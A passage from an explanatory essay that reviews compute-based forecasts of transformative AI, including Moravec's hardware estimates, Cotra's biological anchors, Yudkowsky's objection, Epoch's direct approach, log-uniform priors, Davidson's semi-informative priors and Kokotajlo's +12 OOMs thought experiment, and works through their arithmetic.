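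The machine assumed in the forecast became cheaper because nobody funded the expensive ones. No AI project on the scale of Apollo took place, and by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely. In 1998 Moravec argued that no owner of a $20 million supercomputer would use it to do what any human can do. He reasoned that human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, so he assumed a price of about $1,000 for their "brains".

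The last two forecasts come from Moravec's books *Mind Children* and *Robot*. Between the two books, the requirement rose tenfold and the price fell tenfold, so a dollar had to buy a hundred times as much computing power as before. That takes 6.6 more doublings, which would have delayed the date by 13 years at a doubling time of two years. The date stayed near 2030 because Moravec also revised the price trend. Moravec (1998) reports in *Power and Presence* that computing power doubled every two years until the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s.

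The forecast date depended heavily on the assumed doubling time. By his figures, a personal computer in 1997 provided a little over 100 MIPS, so 100 million MIPS was about 20 doublings away. If we ignore small differences in price, personal computers would reach that level in about 2037 with a doubling time of two years, 2027 with 18 months and 2017 with one year. His own date of about 2030 is closest to the 18-month result.

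It is unclear how much Moravec's estimate of the requirement rose. He remembers the figure in *Mind Children* as 10¹³, but Carlsmith attributes 10¹⁴ to that book, as do Sandberg and Bostrom. If they are right, only the price and the trend changed between the two books. In either case, the forecast date stayed the same for a decade because changes to the inputs roughly cancelled out, so its stability doesn't show that the forecast was reliable.

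### A high estimate with a price limit

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, use a far higher figure for the brain, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest. By "transformative AGI" they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, a stricter standard than AGI, which could be expensive. They list ten things that must happen by 2043, from the invention of suitable algorithms to the avoidance of wars and depressions, and multiply their probabilities to get 0.4%. They give the lowest probability, 16%, to running an AGI for less than $25 an hour for the work of one person.

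They think AGI might need much less computation than the brain, because evolution had to work within limits that engineers can avoid, or much more, because early versions of a technology are usually inefficient. They give an 80% probability that the requirement is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's computation. They also estimate that 2023 hardware was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain, and expect it to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude within 15 years.

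A rough calculation shows how these assumptions lead to 16%. If hardware closes two of the five orders of magnitude, three remain, so AGI meets the price only if it needs at least a thousand times less computation than the brain, or at most roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve over orders of magnitude, centred on the brain estimate and with 80% of the probability within four orders of it, the chance of a requirement that low is 17%, close to the paper's 16%.

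The result of the same calculation depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. With the same curve and hardware forecast, centring the requirement on 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, raises the probability from 17% to 56%. Centring it on his estimate of 10¹⁵ raises it to 79%. Replacing 16% with 79% raises the overall forecast only from 0.4% to about 2%. Even if a lower requirement also made it certain that manufacturers could produce enough chips, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider 46% likely, the overall forecast would be only about 4%, because their doubts about the date rest mostly on the other steps.

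Their figure for the brain is probably too high. It implies between 100,000 and 100 million FLOP for each of the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes that reach synapses every second, while Carlsmith allows at most 100 FLOP per spike. It is hard to see why a neuron would do so much internal calculation when it passes on so little information.

Existing AI also suggests that software can sometimes do a task with far less computation than a high brain estimate would imply. ResNet-152 classifies an image with about 10¹⁰ FLOP. If the whole brain performs 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a thousandth of it would perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in a tenth of a second, a million times as many. The comparison is loose because human vision does far more than name what is in a picture.

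Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can reply that success on one task does not show that general intelligence will need as little computation, and that their wide range already allows for efficient software. They also ask how much computation the AGI that people manage to build by 2043 will use, whereas Carlsmith asks how much would be enough with the right software. Someone could accept 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the answer to Carlsmith's question and still expect the first AGI to use a thousand times more.

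## Estimates of the computation needed to train AGI

In 2020, about $100,000 bought enough chips to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain, but nobody had developed an AGI to run on them. In her AXRP interview, Cotra said that forecasts based on the computation needed to run an AGI tended to place its arrival between 2010 and 2030. She thinks they were too early because they underestimated the cost of finding the right program once computers are powerful enough to run it. By her account, some people expected AGI any day because the hardware was already cheap, while others thought machine learning could not produce it and put it perhaps 70 years away. If the search is expensive but will become affordable within a few decades, that would justify dates in between.

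Training a neural network is a search for values of its many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that make it perform well. Training compute is the amount of computation this search takes. Cotra's 2020 report estimates the training compute needed for transformative AI, which she defines as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles in two and a half years instead of about 25. She thinks a model could do this while being somewhat less capable than a human overall, so her estimate is not exactly an estimate for AGI.

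### From a brain to a training run

For most of her estimates, Cotra uses the formula

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the computation the model performs per subjective second and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs to learn from. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in each data point.

**Model size.** Cotra starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and raises it tenfold, so F is 10¹⁶. A transformative model may not need all of the brain's abilities, which would lower the figure, but engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's, which would raise it. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and capture less detail. Solar panels convert sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do but cost far more to make, so the comparison depends on what one measures.

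Existing neural networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they run. Cotra expects a transformative model to run 0.1 to 10 times per subjective second. That gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, and she settles on about 30. Dividing 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second by 30 gives roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

**Amount of data.** Larger models need more data, and Cotra estimates that a model with P parameters needs 1,700 × P^0.8 data points. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, this gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or about two per parameter. Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues of language models with up to a billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 extended the trend to 175 billion parameters, but the model Cotra describes would be more than a thousand times larger than GPT-3.

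**Experience per data point.** What counts as a data point depends on the task. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, while a system playing the strategy game StarCraft may get feedback only after ten minutes, when it wins or loses. A student who spends an hour on a mathematics problem before checking the answer gets one data point an hour. In evolution, an animal's whole life is one data point, because the feedback is whether it reproduced.

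With a horizon of one year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, the formula gives

10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP

Cotra's median for this case is about 10³⁸. She combines probability distributions, so multiplying single values only roughly approximates her results. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the same multiplication gives 2 × 10³², about twenty times her median for short horizons.

A training run with a one-year horizon would contain 650 trillion years of experience. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, trained on 400,000 years. Many copies of a model can gather experience at the same time, which shortens the run. Cotra mentions evidence that training on 100 million data points may take only about a thousand sequential steps, but she is unsure whether this would make the longest-horizon runs practical.

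### How long the horizon has to be

Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considers any value from one subjective second to several years plausible, a range of about eight orders of magnitude. The training compute is proportional to the horizon length, so it varies by the same factor.

Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3 trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and it was still much less useful than a human in almost any job that involves language. Cotra thinks a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubts that researchers could write such a learning method by hand, so they would have to train a model to be good at learning, which is called meta-learning. Natural selection produced efficient learners by a similar process, in which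 testing each animal took months or years. If developers also need that long to tell which of two models learns better, each data point contains months or years of experience.

Developers may be able to train models for long tasks without waiting to see the outcomes. Parents praise a child for brushing her teeth before they know whether she will get cavities, and human trainers can likewise reward a model for actions they expect to turn out well. Some skills learned on short tasks also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the game Dota played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty minutes. Its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

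A real training run would probably mix horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra considers a case in which a fixed share of the data goes to one-second tasks, the same share of what remains goes to tasks ten times longer, and so on up to about 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80%, but 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer, if it is 20%.

The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* rules out a horizon of seconds, citing measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that show AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But the horizon is the amount of experience behind each learning signal, not the length of task a trained model can complete. If a model learns mainly from signals that each require little experience and then completes tasks that take hours, that is evidence for a short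 horizon and therefore a lower requirement. Cotra said in the interview that she would shift weight towards short horizons if a model learned to solve hour-long puzzles with much less computation than an hour-long horizon implies.

### The six anchors

Cotra makes six estimates, three of which use different ranges of horizon length. Each is based on an anchor, a known quantity from which she estimates the requirement. She gives each anchor a weight, which is her probability that it is the best guide to the minimum computation needed with 2020 algorithms.

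| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
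| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

These figures come from the report itself, and summaries of it give different ones. Epoch AI's 2022 guide gives short horizons a median of 10³² and a weight of 15%, and long horizons a median of 10³⁷ and a weight of 20%. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵, ten thousand times the report's figure.

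Cotra's lifetime anchor is based on the computation a human brain performs in about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplies it by a thousand, partly because machine learning systems need far more experience than people do. For example, AlphaStar's 400,000 years of play equal more than 10,000 of these 32-year lifetimes. Babies may also inherit knowledge that a model would have to learn, such as what faces look like. Cotra gives this anchor the lowest weight because it implies that companies could already have afforded to train a transformative model.

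Cotra regards the long-horizon neural network anchor as a cautious default because it assumes developers find no shortcut for training long-term skills. She estimates an 80% chance that the amount of computation it implies, or less, would be enough. She gives the medium-horizon anchor the most weight because she expects shortcuts to reduce a horizon of months by a factor of 100 to 1,000. She gives the short-horizon anchor 20%, partly because several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computation needed.

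The genome anchor is based on the size of the human genome, about 750 million bytes. Evolution searched for good genomes without adjusting every synapse separately. If developers could also search among such compact descriptions, they would need far fewer data points, but Cotra doubts that they could do so soon. She estimates that training a small model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person would cost a little over $2 million if the genome were the right guide, and about $200 million with an ordinary network. The higher cost would explain why all attempts to build models that learn complex new skills had failed.

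For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumes that the average ancestor had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed about 10⁴ FLOP/s. With 10²¹ of these animals alive at any time, that makes 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds. Developers could probably do better than evolution by using smaller populations and clearer tests of ability, but the count also leaves out everything that happened before neurons existed. Cotra doesn't adjust the estimate in either direction and says that she spent the least time on this anchor.

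### Requirements above and below the anchors

Cotra assigns a 10% probability that even as much computation as evolution performed would not be enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. She could accept 25% but sees no good case for 50% or more. Training AlphaStar took less computation than she estimates evolution performed in one second, which would have produced nothing more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. Machine learning therefore seems far more efficient than natural selection, at least for some skills. When she calculates dates, she lowers this 10% to 3% by 2100 to allow for breakthroughs, as she explained on the AXRP podcast.

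At the low end, she rules out amounts of computation that developers had already used. AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. She argues that if that were enough to train a transformative model, some company would have done so. She therefore gives requirements below 10²³ FLOP a probability of zero and reduces the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with a smaller reduction for higher values. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. People who expected transformative AI within about five years objected that she trusts markets too much and nearly rules out their view in advance.

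The adjustment depends on when it is made. At the fourfold to sixfold yearly growth that Sarma and colleagues report, 10²³ FLOP in 2020 becomes between 4 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. A forecaster who repeated the adjustment now would raise both limits by about four orders of magnitude and so remove at least half of the original lifetime distribution.

### The distribution and the dates

The combined distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude because each anchor has a wide range. The three lowest anchors have 35% of the weight and the medium-horizon anchor has 30%, so the middle of the distribution is close to the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

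A rough calculation shows how this leads to a date around the middle of the century. Cotra takes a dollar to buy about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so a budget of $1 billion buys 10²⁶, which leaves a gap of 8.5 orders of magnitude. Under her assumptions, three things close the gap by 2050:

- Spending on a training run rises to about $1 trillion, which adds three orders of magnitude.
- The price of computation halves every two and a half years, which adds 3.6.
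- Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, which adds between 3 and 4.5.

The total is 9.6 to 11.1 orders of magnitude, so at a steady pace the gap would close between about 2043 and 2047. Cotra's date is later, partly because she expects hardware and algorithms to improve more slowly over time. She also describes 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar as optimistic for 2020.

According to Epoch AI's guide, her model gives transformative AI an 8% probability before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median date is 2052, which she rounds to 2050. She also published conservative and aggressive versions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that the probability of transformative AI by 2036 is 2% in the conservative version, 18% in her best guess and 45% in the aggressive version. The conservative median is 2090.

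Cotra told AXRP that the weights were the most subjective part and had attracted most of the criticism. Weighting all the anchors equally would give a similar median but quite different probabilities for the next five or ten years. She considers the brain's FLOP/s the most important input to get right, because every anchor uses an estimate of brain computation. Among the inputs other than the anchors, she trusted her estimates of algorithmic progress least, and she had "basically nothing to go on" for the level at which it stops. Later evidence suggests that her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress was also the forecast's largest error.

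The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in April 2020. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* mainly criticizes the report's "ecumenical" approach, which spreads probability over several competing methods. Cotra's mixture treats the anchors as rival hypotheses, so adding an extreme one widens the distribution. If the anchors were independent measurements of the same quantity, a statistician would give more weight to the more precise ones and get a narrower distribution than any single anchor provides. That method would be hard to justify here because five of the six anchors depend on the same estimate of the human brain's FLOP/s, and an error in it would affect all five.

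Two years after the report, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives a probability of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, had come to think short-horizon training was more likely to work, and had seen AI advance faster than she expected. The first two changes lowered her estimate of the computation needed, so much of the shift did not depend on computers improving faster.

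### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, thinks we can't use any biological quantity to predict when AGI will arrive. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) argues this through imaginary conversations with forecasters. In the first, set in 1988, Moravec predicts AGI for about 2010. The real Moravec remembers predicting a date at least ten years later.

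Yudkowsky's main argument is that brains and machines use resources differently, so how much one needs is not a useful guide to how much the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He sees no better reason to expect AGI once computers can perform as many operations as a brain, or as all the brains in evolutionary history.

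Yudkowsky also expects researchers to find fundamentally new methods before the 2050s, and a steady rate of algorithmic progress cannot represent that change. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares this to aviation, where nobody could build an aeroplane at any price in 1900 but people could by 1920. For this reason he thought Cotra's dates were too late as well as badly founded.

The objection applies most directly to the lifetime and evolution anchors, which take a biological total as the requirement. The neural network anchors use biology only to set the size of the model, and they also use measurements of how much data real AI systems need. But the requirement depends heavily on that size. In Cotra's formula, a model ten times larger performs ten times as much computation per second and needs about six times as much data, so training it takes more than sixty times as much computation.

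One of Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents, who speaks for Open Philanthropy, suggests that new methods can only reduce the computation AGI needs, so the estimate would still be a soft upper bound. But the dialogue also raises the possibility that people who don't know how to build AGI will at first need far more computation than biology did, in which case the estimate is not an upper bound either.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky replies that most of Yudkowsky's critique concerns assumptions the report does not make about how transformative AI will be developed. He also thinks Yudkowsky misunderstands how the report's compute estimates relate to an overall judgement about when transformative AI will arrive. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful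 for limiting the range of plausible dates.

Cotra had answered a similar doubt in the AXRP interview, a few months before Yudkowsky's essay. She said that people who forecast from their impression of AI's progress give anything from a couple of years to a thousand, because they disagree about what to measure. The anchors at least replace that disagreement with quantities that someone can estimate. They narrowed her own uncertainty to a range of about 10 to 80 years.

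Yudkowsky's comparison with electrical power is a good argument against using any single anchor to predict when AGI will arrive, but a weaker one against using the anchors as an upper bound on the computation needed. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible with 20 watts. Evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP can likewise be evidence that a search of that size is enough, if developers could set up a search at least as good as evolution's. Cotra thinks this is 90% likely, and someone who thinks it much less likely has little reason to accept the upper bound.

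Events have so far supported part of each position. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no fundamentally new method as of 2026 and credits Cotra with expecting progress to come from more computation. But it also considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, and Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come sooner than that, whether or not existing methods were enough.

### A requirement estimated from text

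Epoch AI has tried to estimate the requirement without reference to the brain. Its *Direct Approach Interactive Model* builds on a 2023 report by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who use scaling laws to set a bound on the compute needed to train a transformative model. Barnett also uses this estimate in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. *Now this is forecasting* explains that the approach is "direct" because it starts from the measured performance of AI systems, whereas Cotra starts from an analogy with the brain.

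A scaling law describes how a model's performance improves as developers increase its size, training data or training compute. Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. As compute grows, this error falls toward a minimum. The minimum is above zero because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.

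The smaller this gap is, the more text a reader needs to tell the model's writing from a person's, from perhaps a sentence when the gap is large to many pages, even for an ideal judge, when it is very small. If nobody can distinguish the model's work from a scientist's over a whole research paper, the model can presumably do the reasoning that a paper requires. So a forecaster chooses a length of text, calculates how small the gap must be for the model's writing to pass as a person's over that length, and uses the scaling law to find the compute needed.

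Suppose the gap is g, measured in natural logarithms per token. Each token then adds g, on average, to the logarithm of an ideal judge's odds that a machine wrote the text. To reach odds of ten to one, the judge needs a total of 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), so

tokens needed = 2.3 / g

With a gap of 0.023, the judge can decide after 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. To delay the decision until 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long research paper, the model needs a gap of 0.00023, a hundred times smaller. If every doubling of training compute narrows the gap by 10% (an invented but plausible figure), a hundredfold reduction takes about 44 doublings, or 13 orders of magnitude more compute.

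Real readers miss much of the evidence that an ideal judge would use. If they notice only a tenth of it, the gap can be ten times larger, which lowers the requirement by 6.6 orders of magnitude. The length of the text and the skill of the judge therefore matter about as much here as the horizon length does in Cotra's formula. A forecaster who doesn't base the estimate on the brain still has to choose these values, and a small difference in how fast the gap narrows would also change the result by several orders of magnitude.

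Another objection is that imitating human text is an inefficient way to reach AGI. To write exactly like a scientist, a model has to reproduce her style, habits and typical mistakes, none of which help with the science. Developers could instead reward a system for correct proofs or successful experiments, and it might do useful research long before its writing could pass as a human's. This is a good reason to treat the direct approach's estimate as an upper bound on the computation needed.

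However, this estimate may not be a reliable upper bound. A paper leaves out most of the failed attempts and practical skill behind it, so a model might imitate papers well without being able to do the research they report. The calculation also assumes that scaling laws hold far beyond the range anyone has tested.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its requirement on what AI systems can do. It estimates the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder" from METR's measurements of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of coding task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using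 AI for coding. Basing the requirement on measured abilities makes it easier to check against new models, but it covers the automation of only one profession, and AGI may need considerably more compute.

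## Putting probabilities on an unknown requirement

Cotra weighted her anchors by judgement. A forecaster who trusts none of them still has to decide how likely each possible requirement is. Forecasters in this position usually choose a log-uniform distribution, which assigns the same probability to every order of magnitude in a range.

Suppose a forecaster knows only that AGI needs more effective compute than developers have today, but at most ten billion times as much. If she spread the probability evenly over the number of operations, 90% would fall between one billion and ten billion times today's compute, and only about one part in a billion would fall below ten times today's compute. Someone who doesn't know the scale of the requirement has no grounds for being so sure that it lies near the top of the range. A log-uniform distribution instead gives 10% to each of the ten orders of magnitude.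 Switching units from FLOP to chip-days doesn't change this, because it shifts every value by the same number of orders of magnitude.

Suppose also that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. Recent growth has been slightly faster, at 1.1 to 1.3 orders a year for training compute and algorithmic progress together. In the example, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years, and the median wait is five years.

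If three years pass without AGI, seven orders of magnitude remain, all still equally likely, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/7, or about 14%. The median is now three and a half years away, or six and a half years from the start. The three years without AGI would have raised the chance for the coming year and pushed the median date back by 18 months.

### Where the range ends

With a range of twenty orders of magnitude instead of ten, each year initially has a 5% chance of bringing AGI, and the median wait is ten years. The chance of AGI within five years falls from 50% to 25%, only because the forecaster has changed their opinion about requirements so large that nobody could test them for a decade. After three years without AGI, the chance that the next order of magnitude is enough rises to 1/17, or about 6%.

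The bottom of the range matters less. If the forecaster had started it three orders of magnitude below today's compute, developers would already have tried those three orders without success, and she would be left with the same ten orders at 10% each. The bottom affects the forecast only if it lies above the compute developers have now. If she is sure that the next four orders can't be enough, the other six have a probability of one sixth each, and the median wait rises from five years to seven.

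A fixed upper limit also means that after nine years of failure, a forecaster whose range spans ten orders of magnitude would be certain of AGI in the tenth year. A sensible person would by then suspect that the range was wrong. One remedy is to reserve some probability, say 20%, for requirements above the range.

| Years without AGI | Chance in the next year, ten orders | Ten orders, with 20% reserved above | Twenty orders |
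|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 11% | 6% |
| 6 | 25% | 15% | 7% |
| 9 | 100% | 29% | 9% |

The reserve makes the last years more reasonable, but the forecaster has to choose its size by hand too.

Even if the upper bound is well founded, there may be no reason to spread the probability evenly below it. Suppose the upper bound is the amount of computation that evolution used. A developer with a ten-thousandth of that amount could rerun only a small part of evolution and could not expect the result to be close to human intelligence, so evolution is little evidence that AGI could require far less computation than the total. An even spread makes sense only if there are more efficient methods that might work at each smaller scale. Machine learning may well be such a method, but that claim needs its own evidence.

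### Treating compute as a series of attempts

Davidson took another approach in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He asked what a person should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much effort had gone into the field and that it had not produced AGI. He defined AGI as AI that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than a human's cost, which is stricter than the usual definition.

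Davidson started from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If the sun has risen on each of N days and you know nothing else, the rule gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) that it rises tomorrow. If each year of AI research counts as a failed attempt, the 64 failures by 2020 imply a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten, which is unreasonably high for an ambitious project.

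His "semi-informative priors" correct this by letting the forecaster choose the chance that the first attempt succeeds. (A prior is a probability that a person holds before seeing the evidence in question.) If that chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next attempt is

chance of success = 1 / (N + n/v)

The number v, which Davidson calls "virtual successes", measures how firmly the forecaster holds the initial belief. If the chance of success starts at 1/100, fifty failures lower it to 1/600 when v is 0.1, to 1/150 when v is 1, and to 1/105 when v is 10. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With v = 1 and an initial chance of 1/N, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts after n failures is m/(N + n + m − 1).

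Treating each calendar year as a trial, he settled on a 1/300 chance of success in the first year. He considered how long other scientific fields took to reach ambitious goals (a median of 75 years in his list of eleven successes) and how often mathematicians solve well-known conjectures (about one in 170 each year). He calls all these arguments fairly weak. After 64 years without success, the formula gives a 16/379 chance, or about 4%, of AGI in the 16 years to 2036.

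Under this rule, each failure lowers the chance that the next attempt succeeds, whereas under a log-uniform distribution it raises it. Suppose, in the example with one order of magnitude a year, that each order is an attempt, with a first chance of 1/10 and v = 1. After three failures, the next order has a 1/13 chance of success, about 8%, compared with 14% under the log-uniform distribution. Both methods give 1/10 for the first year, and they differ only in whether they assume a known upper limit on the requirement.

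### What compute adds to Davidson's forecast

An attempt can also be defined as an increase in compute. Davidson counts each 1% rise in the largest amount of compute ever used to develop an AI system as one attempt, so a doubling contains about 70. He uses percentages because his uncertainty about the requirement spans many orders of magnitude and he assumes that each doubling brings a similar amount of progress.

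His inputs are easier to follow in doublings:

1. He starts with the compute that $1 bought in 1956. By 2020 its price had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million. Together that makes 17.7 orders, or 59 doublings, without AGI.
2. He expects the price to fall by another two orders by 2036. If the largest training run then costs $100 million, there will have been 11 more doublings. If it costs $100 billion, there will have been 21.
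3. His central inputs correspond to a chance of about 1/90 for the first doubling.

With v = 1, these numbers give probabilities by 2036 of 11/159 (7%) for the smaller budget and 21/169 (12%) for the larger. The report's own figures are 7% and 13%.

The 1/90 comes from comparing compute with research effort. Over seven years, algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold, equivalent to about five and a half doublings of compute, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute. He also tried three versions based on biology.

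| How the report sets the probabilities | AGI by 2036, $100 million run | AGI by 2036, $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with research effort | 7% | 13% |
| 50% chance by the compute of one human childhood (10²⁴ FLOP) | 9% | 16% |
| 50% chance by the compute of evolution (10⁴¹ FLOP), ignoring failures below 10²¹ | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, with 20% reserved above | 15% | 29% |
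| Average of the four | 11% | 20% |

The average over both budgets is 15%, and his range is 2% to 25%. The evolution version gives a higher chance than the childhood version, even though its expected compute requirement is far higher. It excludes all failures below 10²¹ FLOP, the compute needed to run a brain for two weeks, on the assumption that nobody could have debugged an AGI with less. Developers had barely passed that level by 2020, so little failure counts against this version. The childhood version gave AGI about even odds of arriving by 2020, so the failure to build it by then lowers that version's probability much more.

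The log-uniform result is easy to check. Twenty orders of magnitude share 80% of the probability, so each gets 4%. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and was not AGI, which rules out the first two and a half orders, or 10%. The smaller budget covers the next 3.3 orders, which hold 13% of the original probability. Dividing that by the remaining 90% gives 15%.

Davidson recommends the log-uniform distribution for anyone confident of an upper limit, because his own rule handles such limits badly. Suppose each order of magnitude above 10²⁰ FLOP counts as one attempt, and a forecaster is 90% sure that 10⁴⁰ FLOP is enough. With v = 1, the rule then makes AGI more likely than not by 10²³ FLOP. Raising her confidence to 95% lowers that point to about 10²¹. The rule always leaves a long tail of very high requirements, so it can fit a confident upper limit only by putting much of the probability on very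 low requirements.

The compute used in the largest training run grew four- to sixfold a year between 2020 and 2026. That is 12 to 16 doublings, more than the 11 his lower projection allowed for by 2036. Each of these doublings counts as another failure to produce AGI. If the growth continues, his central rule now gives an 11% to 14% chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036.

The rule is designed not to depend on what AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Lowering them for that reason is harder to defend now that models complete programming tasks that take skilled people hours. He combined versions of the rule that count compute, years and researchers, allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%.

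### Twelve more orders of magnitude

A person can also find her distribution by answering a concrete question. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo asked what people could build with the ideas and algorithms of 2020 and a trillion times more compute (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs), and how likely it was that this would include some form of transformative AI. He considered disagreement about that probability the most important reason forecasts differ, because the question tests whether more compute alone would be enough.

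To make the question concrete, he sketched five projects. "OmegaStar" is a much larger version of the game-playing system AlphaStar that also learns to predict text and talks to billions of people online. "Amp(GPT-7)" starts with a language model of 10¹⁷ parameters, trained on the world's video, audio and text, and then searches for the best way to combine copies of it into larger programs. The other projects evolve artificial creatures, search through engineering designs in simulation, and adjust a rough simulation of a scanned brain until it works. Their compute budgets are around 10³⁴ FLOP.

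Kokotajlo first answered 90%, then lowered this to 80% after discussing it with people who disagreed. He thought the trend of larger models performing better might break, that skills involving long tasks might need as much training as Cotra's long-horizon case assumes, or that something nobody had thought of might be missing. Cotra's median of about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is eleven orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's training used, so her answer would be only a little over 50%.

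An answer of 80% fixes only one point of the distribution. The date also depends on how the forecaster divides that 80% among the twelve orders. At a growth rate of one order a year, an even spread gives a median wait of seven and a half years and a 40% chance within six. Putting all of it in the eleventh and twelfth orders gives a median wait of more than eleven years and zero chance within six. Asking the same question about three, six and nine orders would distinguish these two forecasts.

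This is also the most serious weakness of the sketches as evidence. They describe projects for someone with twelve orders of magnitude more compute, so a reader who finds them convincing has learned little about what six would do. Kokotajlo was confident that if six were enough, transformative AI would come by 2030, and he thought the same was probably true of eight. The forecast dates therefore depend mostly on the probability that these smaller increases would be enough, which the sketches don't address.

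A reviewer also complained that the sketches describe what goes into each project but leave readers to imagine the results. For example, nobody knows whether testing 100 million combinations of language models would be plenty or far too few. Kokotajlo accepted that he could have argued more for the results, and said he had hoped critics would explain why particular designs would fail.

One critic challenged the simulated brain project by considering a simpler animal, the worm *C. elegans*. He estimated that simulating a hundred generations of a hundred worms, each for a day, would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and cost $3. He argued that if search could fill the gaps in our knowledge of the brain, someone should already have produced a convincing simulated worm. Kokotajlo replied that a worm may be harder to simulate per neuron, because its genes can specify each of its few neurons separately.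 He still gave the brain project a better than even chance of working, although he thought it the least likely of the five to work. The critic's point seems stronger, since the worm would be affordable to simulate even if it were a thousand times harder.

At the rates given above, effective compute has grown by about seven orders of magnitude since 2020 without producing transformative AI, which rules out part of each distribution. Someone who spread 80% probability evenly over twelve orders of magnitude should rule out 47 of those percentage points and now be about 63% confident that the remaining five orders are enough. For someone who spread 50% evenly over the same range, that confidence should be 29%.

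### Adding uncertainty about growth

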